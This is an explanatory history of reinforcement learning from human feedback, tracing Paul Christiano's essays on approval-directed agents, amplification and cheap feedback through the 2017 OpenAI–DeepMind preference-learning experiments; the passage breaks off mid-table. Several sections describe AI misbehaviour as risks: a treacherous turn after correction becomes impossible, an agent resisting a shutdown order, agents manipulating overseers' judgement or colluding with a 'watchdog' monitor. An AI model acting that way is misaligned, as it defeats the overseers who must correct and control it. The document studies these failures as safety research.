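# How human-feedback reward learning went from Paul Christiano's essays to OpenAI and DeepMind practice

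## The technique, the people and the question of what made it succeed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems. People compare samples of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and the system is then trained to produce behaviour that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, and developers have since applied it to Google DeepMind's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Its best-known early advocate was Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, who between about 2014 and 2016 published essays proposing that AI systems learn from human judgements of their actions. In June 2017 a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a version of the idea worked on video games and simulated robots. People close to the events still disagree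 about why the proposal was so widely adopted, and about whether it needed the particular grants and laboratories that supported it.

### How a system learns from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do a backflip. At each time step, the robot's software receives an observation, which includes the robot's height and the speed of its joints, and sends back an action, which sets how hard to drive each joint. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Here it is a neural network that acts at random at the start of training. After each action, the software receives a reward, a single number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

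Somebody has to supply that number. In a video game the score will usually do. A backflip has no score, so a programmer must write a formula, and OpenAI's researchers spent two hours on theirs. In words, it comes to this:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The robot learned to flip, but the researchers found the result much less elegant than the flip they got from human feedback. The weights in the formula are guesses, and a policy trained on them will do whatever scores well under the formula, whether or not it looks like a backflip.

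A person watching the robot can recognise a backflip far more easily than define one. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a body very unlike their own. A person could instead give the rewards directly, but the backflip policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice, and harder tasks take thousands, so paying someone to score all of it would be too expensive.

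The remedy is a reward model, a second neural network that stands in for the person. Every so often the person sees two short clips of the robot and picks the one that comes closer to a backflip. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of each clip, and the sum over a clip, R, gives the predicted chance that the person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

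If clip A totals one point more than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73%; with a three-point lead, it is about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the person's choices. The policy is trained to score highly on the reward model, as it would be in a game, and its newer attempts supply the clips for the next comparisons. The backflip took about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of one person's time. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) call the reward model a "reward predictor" and stress that the design separates learning the goal from learning how to reach it.

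The scheme carries over to text with few changes. The policy is now a language model, an action is the next fragment of text, and a labeller, usually a paid contractor, compares two or more answers to the same request. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns without any reward to imitate example answers written by people. How much the reward stage adds to fine-tuning matters a good deal for the history, because reward learning is less of a turning point if the simpler method works nearly as well.

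### The people and the two laboratories

In 2016 OpenAI was a new non-profit laboratory with large funding pledges but few results. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others had founded it in San Francisco in December 2015. DeepMind was better established. It had begun in London in 2010, Google had bought it in 2014, and in March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's strongest Go players.

Five people recur in this history. Paul Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, worked at OpenAI from that year until the start of 2021 and ran its language model alignment team. He led the research for the 2017 paper, according to *Paul Christiano*, a profile by METR, an evaluation organisation that began as a project of his own research centre. Dario Amodei managed Christiano at OpenAI and is now chief executive of Anthropic. Jan Leike and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders,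 did the work at DeepMind. Leike had joined after a short fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was later first author of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which made learned rewards the centre of a long-term plan for getting AI agents to act as their users intend. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, built the group that applied the method to language models, and later left for DeepMind.

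Much of what outsiders know about the order of events inside OpenAI comes from Christiano himself, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), which defends the work against critics who thought it had sped up dangerous AI. That context affects how to read his account, because a researcher who answers such critics by saying that others would have built the method anyway takes less credit for it but also less blame.

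Christiano has had ties to both OpenAI and one of its funders. Filan (2021), interviewing him for the podcast AXRP, introduced him as a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that funded much early AI safety work, including at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) dates his return to OpenAI to 9 September 2026 and reports that he joined the boards of both the company and its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. According to the Foundation's more exact account, he sits on its board and its Safety and Security Committee, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. A month before the appointment, Christiano (2026) announced in *Returning to ARC* that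 he was again executive director of the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he founded in 2021.

Readers of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) asked what he had signed when he left in 2021. He replied that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement and that he holds no OpenAI equity. One reader described the agreement as barring disparagement of the company, among other things, but Christiano disputes that reader's source on the agreement's legal and practical effect. The 2023 account predates the board seat, and anyone can check much of its chronology against the dates of published papers. His estimates of what would have happened without him, or without OpenAI, are harder to check and call for more caution.

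### From the first essays to InstructGPT

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Christiano publishes essays on "approval-directed" agents, which take the action a human overseer would rate highest. He dates his first post on training from human evaluations to 2015. |
| 2016 | Christiano publishes an essay on "prosaic" alignment, meaning the alignment of AI built with roughly existing methods. With Amodei and four others he also writes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. |
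| 2017 | Christiano starts full-time at OpenAI. |
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind publish the joint paper on learning from human preferences. |
| Mid-2017 | Irving joins OpenAI. Christiano and a colleague, Alec Radford, try the method on a small language model and do not think the result worth scaling up. |
| November 2018 | Leike and others at DeepMind set out reward modelling as a research direction. |
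| 2019 | Irving's team at OpenAI completes its first RLHF project on language models. |
| 2020 | The same team, now under Christiano, publishes a follow-up on summarising text that he later described as seemingly ready for production. |
| Start of 2021 | Christiano leaves OpenAI. Leike moves there from DeepMind and takes over the team. |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases InstructGPT. |

The product came nearly five years after the joint paper. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, and later estimated that his timetable had been too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

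### Three events that people call "becoming mainstream"

Accounts of RLHF often treat its success as one event. It is more useful to separate three, since each had different requirements.

In June 2017, three researchers from OpenAI and three from DeepMind demonstrated that a policy could learn fairly complex behaviour from an affordable number of human comparisons. For a typical Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and human labour, at the US minimum wage, about $36.

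The method reached a product in 2022, when OpenAI offered InstructGPT to paying customers. By then it needed a capable language model to start from, a staff of labellers, software for training large models by reinforcement learning, and managers who thought customers would notice the difference.

Routine use at both laboratories is harder to date. Here, routine use means that OpenAI and DeepMind apply human feedback as a normal stage in building their main models, rather than trying it in a research project. It depends on decisions that two competing companies make again with each new model, and much of it happened after Christiano had left.

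Something that caused one of these events may not have caused the others. A small grant could plausibly have brought forward a demonstration that cost tens of dollars a run, without affecting what DeepMind did with its chatbots years later.

### The rival explanations and what would support them

The question is how different things would have been without a given person, grant or laboratory. Christiano says he never doubted that somebody would build RLHF sooner or later. If he is right, any single cause affected only how many months or years earlier the method arrived, and perhaps who developed it first.

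One explanation credits philanthropic grants, which can pay for thinking that no company yet wants. Some grants did come first, contrary to what people often say. Christiano held a $50,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute for closely related work, and OpenAI received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. But the explanation also needs evidence that a grant changed what someone did, for instance by keeping a researcher on the problem who would otherwise have dropped it, or by committing a laboratory to safety work it had not planned. The case for grants is weaker if the recipient would have written the same essays on a doctoral stipend, or if the money reached a laboratory after it had chosen its projects.

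Another explanation credits the laboratories, which could have contributed computing power, colleagues or institutional backing. If computing power was decisive, there should be experiments that outsiders could not have paid for. The 2017 figures make that doubtful for the demonstration but leave it open for the product. If colleagues were decisive, particular people should have changed the course of the work. Amodei is at least one candidate, since Christiano recalls that he considered using simulated feedback in the first project until Amodei persuaded him to go straight to human judgements. Institutional backing is the hardest to assess. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" thanks both laboratories for encouraging the collaboration, but researchers usually thank their employers. Better evidence would be a laboratory that kept funding the work through a period of disappointing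 results, or a similar idea that stalled because no employer backed it.

The remaining explanation is that the field was ready for the method and someone else would soon have developed it. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014, and claim scaling it up to modern deep learning as their own contribution. The reinforcement learning algorithms they relied on dated from 2015 and 2016, so others had little time to take that step first. Evidence that independent teams arrived at the same method at about the same time would strongly support this explanation. So would a substitute that worked nearly as well, because RLHF in particular would then have mattered little. But Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke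 to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. This counts against the explanation, because an idea that most experts dismiss can go unused for years after the tools for it exist.

It is hard to identify teams that took up RLHF independently of Christiano. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he would be more impressed by RLHF groups at organisations that owed nothing to Christiano's involvement or opinions. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano named John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist at OpenAI, as someone who would have built RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka did not accept the example. He said Schulman was also partly motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that the method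 would speed up commercial AI.

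## The essays on approval, amplification and affordable feedback

Between 2014 and 2016 Christiano developed his proposal in a series of short public essays. In *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he presented them as speculations on the design of safe and efficient AI systems, and acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The earliest essays are about what an AI system should aim at if nobody can write down its goal. Later ones deal with the cost of the human judgement that his answer required.

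### Approval in place of goals

When Christiano published *Approval directed agents* on 1 December 2014, most people thinking about AI safety were considering machines that pursue goals, and asking how to make those goals agreeable to humans. He proposed a system that has no goal of that sort. His example has a person called Hugh, the overseer, and an AI system called Arthur, which chooses every action in the same way:

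1. Arthur considers each action open to it.
2. It estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give the action after thinking about it at length (a few hours, say).
3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The contrast with a goal-directed agent is easiest to see with the two rules side by side:

Approval-directed: choose the action a that maximises E[Hugh's rating of a]

Goal-directed: choose the action a that maximises E[U(what happens after a)]

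E is the expected value, an average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability, and U is a formula for how good an outcome is. The rules differ in whose understanding of the consequences counts. A goal-directed chess program plays the strongest move it can find. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think strongest, and rejects a brilliant sacrifice if Hugh would still think it a blunder after hours of study. Christiano concedes that Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can act.

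Hugh mostly does not have to be present, because Arthur predicts his ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. Arthur can make a choice in a fraction of a second by predicting how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought, with the help of assistants, powerful computers or hindsight. Hugh can also rate very small steps. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choice of which line to examine next, and the final move would follow from those choices. If Arthur takes billions of such steps and each would survive hours of Hugh's scrutiny, the system could play much better than Hugh does.

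Hugh has to rate carefully, though. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses and runs a 1% risk of disaster to avoid a delay. Christiano suggests that Hugh should mark down risky behaviour even when it turns out well, and that his ratings should reflect how bad each outcome would be. For instance, Hugh could give 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for crossing one that collapses and 0.995 for waiting. Crossing would then have an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur would wait.

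Christiano preferred this design largely because of how it handles mistakes. A capable system with the wrong goal has a motive to hide the fault and resist repair, since repair would keep it from reaching that goal. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur merely acts half-heartedly, and somebody soon notices. Arthur also has few fixed commitments for its designers to get wrong. When something unforeseen happens, it does what Hugh would approve of, which may include changing its own design or accepting a different overseer. *Abstract approval-direction*, written about a year later, gives the example of an agent whose users have firmly told it to turn off, but which believes it could serve them better by continuing to run. The agent shuts down if the overseer would rate that more highly.

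Christiano also thought approval was easier to define than a good outcome. An overseer can judge an action using only the information the AI system has, whereas judging a whole future might require more knowledge than humanity yet has. He illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To give ratings that lead the agent to choose well, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the agent's evidence, without finding out where it actually is.

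Step 2 is the weak point because Arthur has to predict Hugh, and a system that is very good at prediction might pursue goals internally in order to predict well. Christiano replied that Arthur could choose its internal steps by approval too, running a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. He thought that whether anyone could really build such a system was probably the most important question to follow up. A related worry is that an agent seeking high ratings will find actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. "Abstract approval-direction" raises a stronger form of this worry. When a person is going to look at a proposed action, a powerful agent has an incentive to choose one that distorts the person's judgement merely by being seen. Christiano noted that some safety researchers considered this a reason to reject the whole approach.

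The 2014 essay is much less definite about how Arthur would learn the ratings. Christiano considered several possibilities, starting with a system that could answer the question "how would Hugh rate this?" in English. He was less comfortable with the hardest case, a system that had only labelled examples to learn from. He also doubted that approval-directed agents could come from a black-box search, in which designers try many candidate systems and keep those whose behaviour scores well. In notes he later added to the essay, he dropped that doubt. He now believed that designers could train such agents almost entirely by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network step by step to reduce its errors, and he noted that this was closest to the case of learning from examples. The 2014 essay therefore contains the objective that RLHF later approximated, but Christiano had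 not yet settled on the method.

### A person who judges one decision in 100,000

Even a system that predicts ratings needs some real ones to learn from. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a way to keep their number small. Each time the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin, which in his example comes up heads 0.001% of the time. The system describes the situation to a person only if the coin comes up heads, and the person may give feedback long after the event. Whatever the result, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin had come up heads.

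A warehouse of machines making 10 million decisions a day would then send about 100 of those decisions to a human overseer. At three minutes each, that is five hours' work. The overseer can spend much longer on each decision than the machine did, and can be a committee or, as Christiano suggests with some reservations, an entire democracy. He argued against letting the probability of consulting the overseer fall to zero, because a weak system needs regular examples to predict people well and an overseer whom nobody consults for years may forget what the job involves.

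Under this arrangement, the machine may misjudge what the overseer would say, but it will not act on preferences that the overseer does not share. Christiano proposed a test of whether the misjudgements matter. Researchers could record the circumstances of a decision, let people deliberate over it at length, and then check whether the machine or a person deciding on the spot had better predicted their conclusion. If the machine predicts careful human judgement better than hurried humans do, the case against letting it decide is much weaker.

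Christiano rounded up his first essays in a LessWrong post titled *Recent AI safety work*. One reader asked how Arthur, the approval-directed agent, differed from a computer simulation of Hugh, its overseer. Christiano replied that a prediction can be better or worse, so a programmer could build a crude approval-directed agent straight away, and that the overseer could use the agent's help in deciding what to approve. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary statistical methods, like those that predict whether a customer will buy something, could already predict approval in limited settings. A third proposed that the system invent thousands of scenarios and ask people to judge its choices. Such comments take little effort to write, but they suggest that some readers did not find the idea of collecting approval data and training on it far-fetched.

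*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure with two learning algorithms, which Christiano calls A and B. A proposes an action, and about 99% of the time the system takes it without consulting B. In the remaining cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't, the system goes ahead. If B does, a human operator scores both algorithms. A gets +1 for a good proposal and −1 for a bad one, while B gets +1 for a justified challenge and −1 for an unjustified one. Then A proposes again. If B challenged one in ten of the proposals it saw, the operator would review only one action in a thousand. Christiano did not expect the procedure to perform well, but he stressed that it was code "we could literally write today", which he thought unusual among plans meant to keep working as AI became more capable.

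Sampling works for errors that recur, because a person will eventually see one and the system will learn from the correction. It offers little protection against a single disastrous act, because somebody who reviews one decision in 100,000, perhaps days late, will almost certainly miss it. Safety then depends on whether the system foresees that the person would object. If it doesn't, later feedback can't undo the damage. Christiano acknowledged in "Concrete approval-directed agents" that people can use feedback to fix only the failures they survive, and that for some problems even a few failures are too many.

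The extreme case is what AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while people can correct it and turns against them once they can't. In his 2023 account of the work, Christiano listed this among the difficulties he had expected since 2015. Such a turn might happen too quickly for anyone to detect or correct, and its probability is hard to estimate during training. He was interested in adversarial training as a remedy, in which people or other AI systems deliberately look for situations that would make the system misbehave, so that the failure happens in training. This method increases the number of judgements someone has to make.

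### Stronger overseers: amplification and distillation

Christiano's critics also asked what happens when the overseer does not understand the action. In *Reward engineering* (2016), he borrowed the title term from Daniel Dewey, another safety researcher, to describe replacing a target that is hard to train on with a more convenient one that is itself the product of machine learning. By May 2016 he had narrowed this to a specific problem. An agent will learn to do whatever earns a high reward, so how should an overseer work out rewards that make good behavior the agent's best strategy?

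Christiano simplified the problem by assuming that the overseer is smarter than the agent, and found that the overseer could still fail. Suppose the agent is asked for an original picture and copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent has to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every existing picture to rule out copying. The agent knows how it arrived at its action, but the overseer can't learn this through intelligence alone.

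Christiano proposed showing the overseer how the agent had chosen its action, or training the agent to explain itself, for instance by pointing out which pictures in its training data most resembled its own. The aims of such training conflict, because the agent is supposed to earn a high rating and also to supply the information that might lower it.

The difficulty is worse when the agent is smarter than its overseer. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano reports the objection that approval-directed decisions can never be better than the overseer's judgement, although people will eventually want AI systems to decide better than any human. His solution was to let the overseer, Hugh, consult AI systems while he judges. The agent then has to satisfy Hugh and his assistants together, and that team can grow more capable along with the agent.

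In 2016 he turned this into a proposal called ALBA, which repeats two operations. Amplification creates a stronger overseer by having a person work on a question with several copies of an AI system. This team is capable but slow and resource-intensive. Distillation trains a single fast system to reproduce the team's judgements or answers, and copies of that system are used in the next round of amplification.

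As an example of the loop, suppose Hugh wants a system that answers questions about a 100-page book with ten chapters of ten pages each, but he has time to read only one page per question.

- **Start.** Hugh trains a system, A0, to answer questions about single pages. He can check its answers himself by reading the page.
- **Round one.** To judge an answer about a whole chapter, Hugh gives one page to each of ten copies of A0, asks each a question and puts the replies together. This is the amplification. He then trains a new system, A1, on the judgements that he and the copies reach, until A1 can answer questions about a chapter in a single step. This is the distillation.
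- **Round two.** To judge an answer about the whole book, Hugh gives one chapter to each of ten copies of A1 and again combines ten replies. Training on these judgements produces A2, which answers questions about 100 pages directly.

At each stage, Hugh breaks a question into parts, reads ten short replies and combines them into an answer, so he never has to read the book himself. Each further round lets the system handle text ten times as long, and the overseer is always slightly more capable than the system it is training.

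The same example shows how errors can accumulate. Suppose that A0 misreads one page in a hundred, that a single misread page spoils the final answer, and that nobody catches any mistakes. An answer about a chapter is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. An answer about the book is wrong with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, even if distillation adds no errors. Hugh can reduce the risk by asking overlapping questions and comparing the replies, but this takes more work. Some questions also may not divide into parts. Ten people who each read a different chapter of a novel probably can't settle whether it is good by exchanging notes.

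Christiano had already set out several of the conditions for success in "Concrete approval-directed agents", where the operator can also call on other AI systems for help. The systems must be nearly as good at explaining their actions as at choosing them. The operator and the AI assistants must together be able to tell a sound explanation from an unsound one. And the systems must not learn to produce actions that are useless or harmful but immune to criticism. As a warning about this last condition, he described an earlier version of the scheme, in which a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" program screened everything before the operator saw it. He removed the watchdog after realising that the more capable systems might find ways to communicate with it, in which case its limitations would guarantee nothing. He said this might be a sign of further surprises.

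He also distinguished between recoverable and unrecoverable attacks. If A tries to deceive the operator, B or another assistant can expose the deception. But a threat to the operator, or a break-in that registers approval before anyone consults B, leaves no chance of a rebuttal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, complained in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that too much of the scheme remained unspecified. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano would give an answer that dealt with it but, in Yudkowsky's view, made another one worse. Yudkowsky could find no concrete version in which everything worked at once. This was a fair criticism of a plan that existed mainly as essays. Christiano believed that experiments could answer it better than argument, and OpenAI researchers later tried amplification on simple problems.

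But Christiano could not begin with such experiments. Each round of ALBA requires training on the judgement of a more expensive overseer than the last, since Hugh with ten assistants is slower than Hugh alone. If training a system on the judgement of one unassisted person was too expensive, amplification was too. In 2023 he explained that he had expected the simple form of RLHF to have problems, and that he had worked on it partly to make research on fixing them possible.

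### Bringing down the cost

Training on examples of good work takes the least human time, because people produce the examples once and they can be reused indefinitely. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano uses a question-answering system to explain why this did not satisfy him. A standard training set pairs each question with a human-written answer, and any very different answer counts as worthless, however good it is. The system therefore has to answer the way people do, even where it would do better by other means. For example, its clearest answers might be in stilted, mechanical language, or it might lack some piece of common knowledge and ought to admit this instead of guessing. People who write example answers rarely demonstrate either behavior, because they have no need to.

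He made the same point in 2016 with a tower of blocks. A person stacks the blocks quickly, and the tower stands 99 times out of 100. A clumsier robot that copies the quick movements knocks the tower over every time. The robot ought to stack slowly, but the person never does, so it has no slow stacking to copy. Inferring the person's goal from the same demonstrations is also difficult, because if every tower is perfect, the robot cannot tell whether a person who had to choose would prefer a tall tower or a stable one.

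Having a person score the robot's own attempts avoids both difficulties, but each score applies only to the particular answer or movement the person scored. As the system changes, it produces new ones that need new scores, and a different system needs its own set. Christiano believed that the cost of collecting these scores was already a serious obstacle to research on AI control, including his own.

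Christiano's main suggestion was to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings, as what researchers later called a reward model does. The evaluator would be trained alongside the question-answering system, so that people could keep correcting the evaluator as the answers changed. He called the approach "very straightforward" in some sense, but suspected it would be hard to get working well.

Christiano was unsure whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare several answers, but he saw an advantage in comparisons. People become stricter as a system improves, so an answer that earns eight out of ten in the first week may deserve four a month later, and somebody would have to keep adjusting the scale. The judgement that one answer is better than another does not go out of date in this way. But comparisons don't record how much better one answer is, and for a rare disaster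 the size of the difference is what matters. In the bridge example, the system would learn only that waiting is better than crossing.

Christiano listed other ways to reduce the amount of human feedback needed. With active learning, the system asks people about the cases that will teach it most instead of a random selection. There is little point in asking about an answer full of gibberish if the evaluator can already predict with confidence that a person will reject it. A learner can also use unrated data. In "Learn policies or goals?", Christiano imagines an agent that has to win the approval of aliens. It could watch how they live, work out what they seem to want, and help them get it. It would then need only enough ratings to confirm that the aliens approve of actions that get them what they want.

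In 2016 Christiano called the general problem semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a name that machine learning researchers would recognise. The agent must do well in every episode, meaning every attempt at its task, but it is told its reward in only a few and must infer the reward in the rest from those. Researchers can study this without employing people to give feedback. They can hide a video game's score most of the time and measure how much worse the agent does.

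How much an evaluator saves depends on the length of training. Let N be the number of answers that a system produces while it learns. Without an evaluator, people have to judge all N. With one, they make an initial set of M judgements to get it started, and then check a small fraction, k, of what the system produces:

judgements without an evaluator = N

judgements with an evaluator = M + kN

Suppose that N is one million, M is 5,000, and people check one answer in 200, so k is 0.005. These figures are invented but plausible. With the evaluator, people make 5,000 + 5,000 = 10,000 judgements instead of 1,000,000. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work, instead of about 8,300 hours, or four years. If active learning allowed people to skip half of those 10,000 cases, the job would take one week.

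The gap widens as training gets longer. With ten million answers, unaided people would need more than 40 years, while the evaluator would need 55,000 judgements, or about 460 hours. But the calculation assumes that, in a run of one million answers, an evaluator trained on 10,000 judgements is roughly right about the other 990,000. If it is consistently wrong, the system will learn to exploit the error, and people will have to check a larger share of the answers to detect it. In 2016, people could find the right values of M and k for a given task only by experiment.

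In his 2023 account, Christiano wrote that his first post "on this topic" appeared in 2015, and he was probably referring to "Efficient feedback". "Approval directed agents" had come out in December 2014, so he may have misremembered the year. More likely, by "this topic" he meant training on human evaluations that are expensive to collect, which the 2014 essay barely mentions and "Efficient feedback" discusses throughout. "Efficient feedback" existed by 24 January 2016, the date of an archived copy of "Reward engineering" that links to it. "Concrete approval-directed agents" is another candidate, because in it the operator rates a sample of actions and the system trains on the ratings. Whichever post he meant, Christiano had described the main parts of the method a year or more before he joined OpenAI full-time.

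By Christiano's account, many alignment researchers he talked to before 2017 shared the view of most machine learning researchers that human evaluations were too expensive to train on. He says they expected the approach to fail for that reason, so they had little interest in the deeper difficulties that worried him, such as overseers who cannot understand what they are judging. He was recalling this years later, and his work looks more original if the account is accurate. His essay "Learn policies or goals?", written while the argument was still going on, offers some support. In it he writes that many researchers objected to his proposal on practical grounds, and one of the three objections he lists is that training a system's decisions directly requires expensive feedback on individual decisions. He does not say who the researchers were or how many he had asked.

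They had a reasonable case. Christiano agreed that feedback was too expensive at the time, and wrote in "Efficient feedback" that he did not think existing techniques were good enough for the uses he had in mind. Unlike them, he expected that a modest amount of research could bring the cost down, and thought the research was worth doing for the sake of safety.

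## The 2017 algorithm and what its experiments showed

Christiano and his critics had disagreed most about whether training a modern learning system on human judgement would take too much human effort. In June 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind tested this on video games and simulated robots, where almost anybody can tell good behaviour from bad after a few minutes' practice. The results are therefore good evidence about the effort required, but weak evidence about what happens when an overseer cannot follow what the system is doing.

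### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues ran the three parts of the method asynchronously. The policy practised on predicted rewards, people compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, and the reward model trained on their choices. The policy kept practising while people compared clips, so its reward changed as new choices arrived.

The person can pick the left clip, pick the right clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the software discards pairs marked "can't tell". Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, and they took three to five seconds on an average pair. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen", with a sentence or two on what that meant for each task. For the one-legged robot, it meant moving its centre to the right, with height as the tiebreaker.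 Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They were also told to judge only what the clip showed, so an agent earned no credit for having reached an advanced level.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the formula given earlier converts the totals for two clips into the chance that a person will prefer clip A. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one will beat the other.

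Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to what the person actually chose:

loss = −Σ [ m_A × ln P(A preferred to B) + m_B × ln P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum covers all the stored comparisons. If the person chose clip A, m_A is 1 and m_B is 0. If they chose clip B, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5.

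Suppose two clips have three moments each (a real Atari clip has 25), and the reward model currently gives them these numbers:

Clip A: 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8

Clip B: 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3

P(A preferred to B) = exp(0.8) / (exp(0.8) + exp(1.3)) ≈ 0.378

The model predicts a 37.8% chance that the person will pick A, and the person picks A. The loss for this pair is −ln 0.378, or about 0.97. If the person had picked B, it would have been about 0.47. Training raises the predicted rewards for the moments in A and lowers those for the moments in B. If the totals move to 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B, the predicted chance of choosing A rises to 55% and the loss falls to 0.60. One choice cannot show which moment of clip A was the good one. The model can learn that only from other pairs in which similar moments appear alongside different ones.

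People also press the wrong key now and then, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of choices are random:

adjusted P = 0.9 × P + 0.05

If a rater mistakenly chose A when the reward model scored B six points higher, the penalty without the adjustment would be about 6, and training would distort the model to fit the mistake. With the adjustment, the penalty would be about 3.

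Christiano had seen that comparisons barely reflect how much worse a disaster is, and the same arithmetic confirms this. If A's lead grows from five points to fifty, the adjusted probability rises only from 94.4% to 95%.

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy on these predicted rewards with existing algorithms, one for the robots and another for Atari, using settings that already worked for ordinary rewards. They changed only the setting that controls how much the robot policies experiment with varied actions, because a policy that settles early on one behaviour may never try another that the changing reward later favours. Needing so few changes helped later adoption, because a laboratory could add human feedback to a training system it already had.

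### Choosing the next question

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the stored comparisons, and rewarded the policy with the average of their predictions. The software also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar behaviour and to differ where the models have little data. For each question, the software drew about ten candidate pairs, got a prediction from every model, and selected the pair on which the predictions varied most.

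Three invented candidates show how this works. The entries are each model's predicted chance that the person will prefer clip A.

| Candidate pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clip is plainly better | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |
| The clips are about equally good | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.0003 |
| The models disagree | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.107 |

The person sees the last pair. The middle one is just as hard to predict, but all three models give it roughly even odds, so an answer would probably improve them little. If all three models are confidently wrong in the same way, however, their variance is low and the software is unlikely to show the person that pair.

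Comparisons also become less frequent as training goes on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of them come from an untrained policy moving at random. The rate then falls to half its starting level after two million frames and to a quarter after six million. The reward model needs many early comparisons to be useful, but also some later ones, because a better policy reaches situations that the untrained one never did.

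### Tests against a known score

The main experiments used tasks that already had a score, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the policy. This let them compare training on human choices with training on the true score. They also tried synthetic feedback, in which a program always prefers the clip with the higher true score. Atari games display the score, so the team blacked out that part of the screen. Robot simulations usually stop when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so the team replaced the stops with a penalty that the policy had to learn from feedback.

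The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to moving an ant-like robot to the right. With 700 human comparisons, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true score, though training was less stable. Human comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones, depending on the task. But on the Ant task, human feedback clearly outperformed synthetic feedback, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer a robot standing upright. The task's true score also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

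Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, whereas the others are averages of five. One of the researchers made the human choices for two of the eight tasks because time was short. The results show that the method works on such tasks, but there were too few runs with human feedback to show how reliably it works.

Policies trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success before the success arrives. One of their paper's three reviewers for NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, found that explanation unsatisfying, arguing that synthetic feedback gives only partial information about the true reward and so should produce strictly worse results. In the conference version, Christiano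 and colleagues add that the scale of the rewards or the changed exploration setting may account for the difference, in which case part of the advantage did not come from the feedback.

The seven Atari games were harder. Human judges made 5,500 comparisons per game.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic feedback matched it or came close with 3,300 comparisons. |
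| Seaquest | Synthetic feedback came near it eventually, but learned more slowly. |
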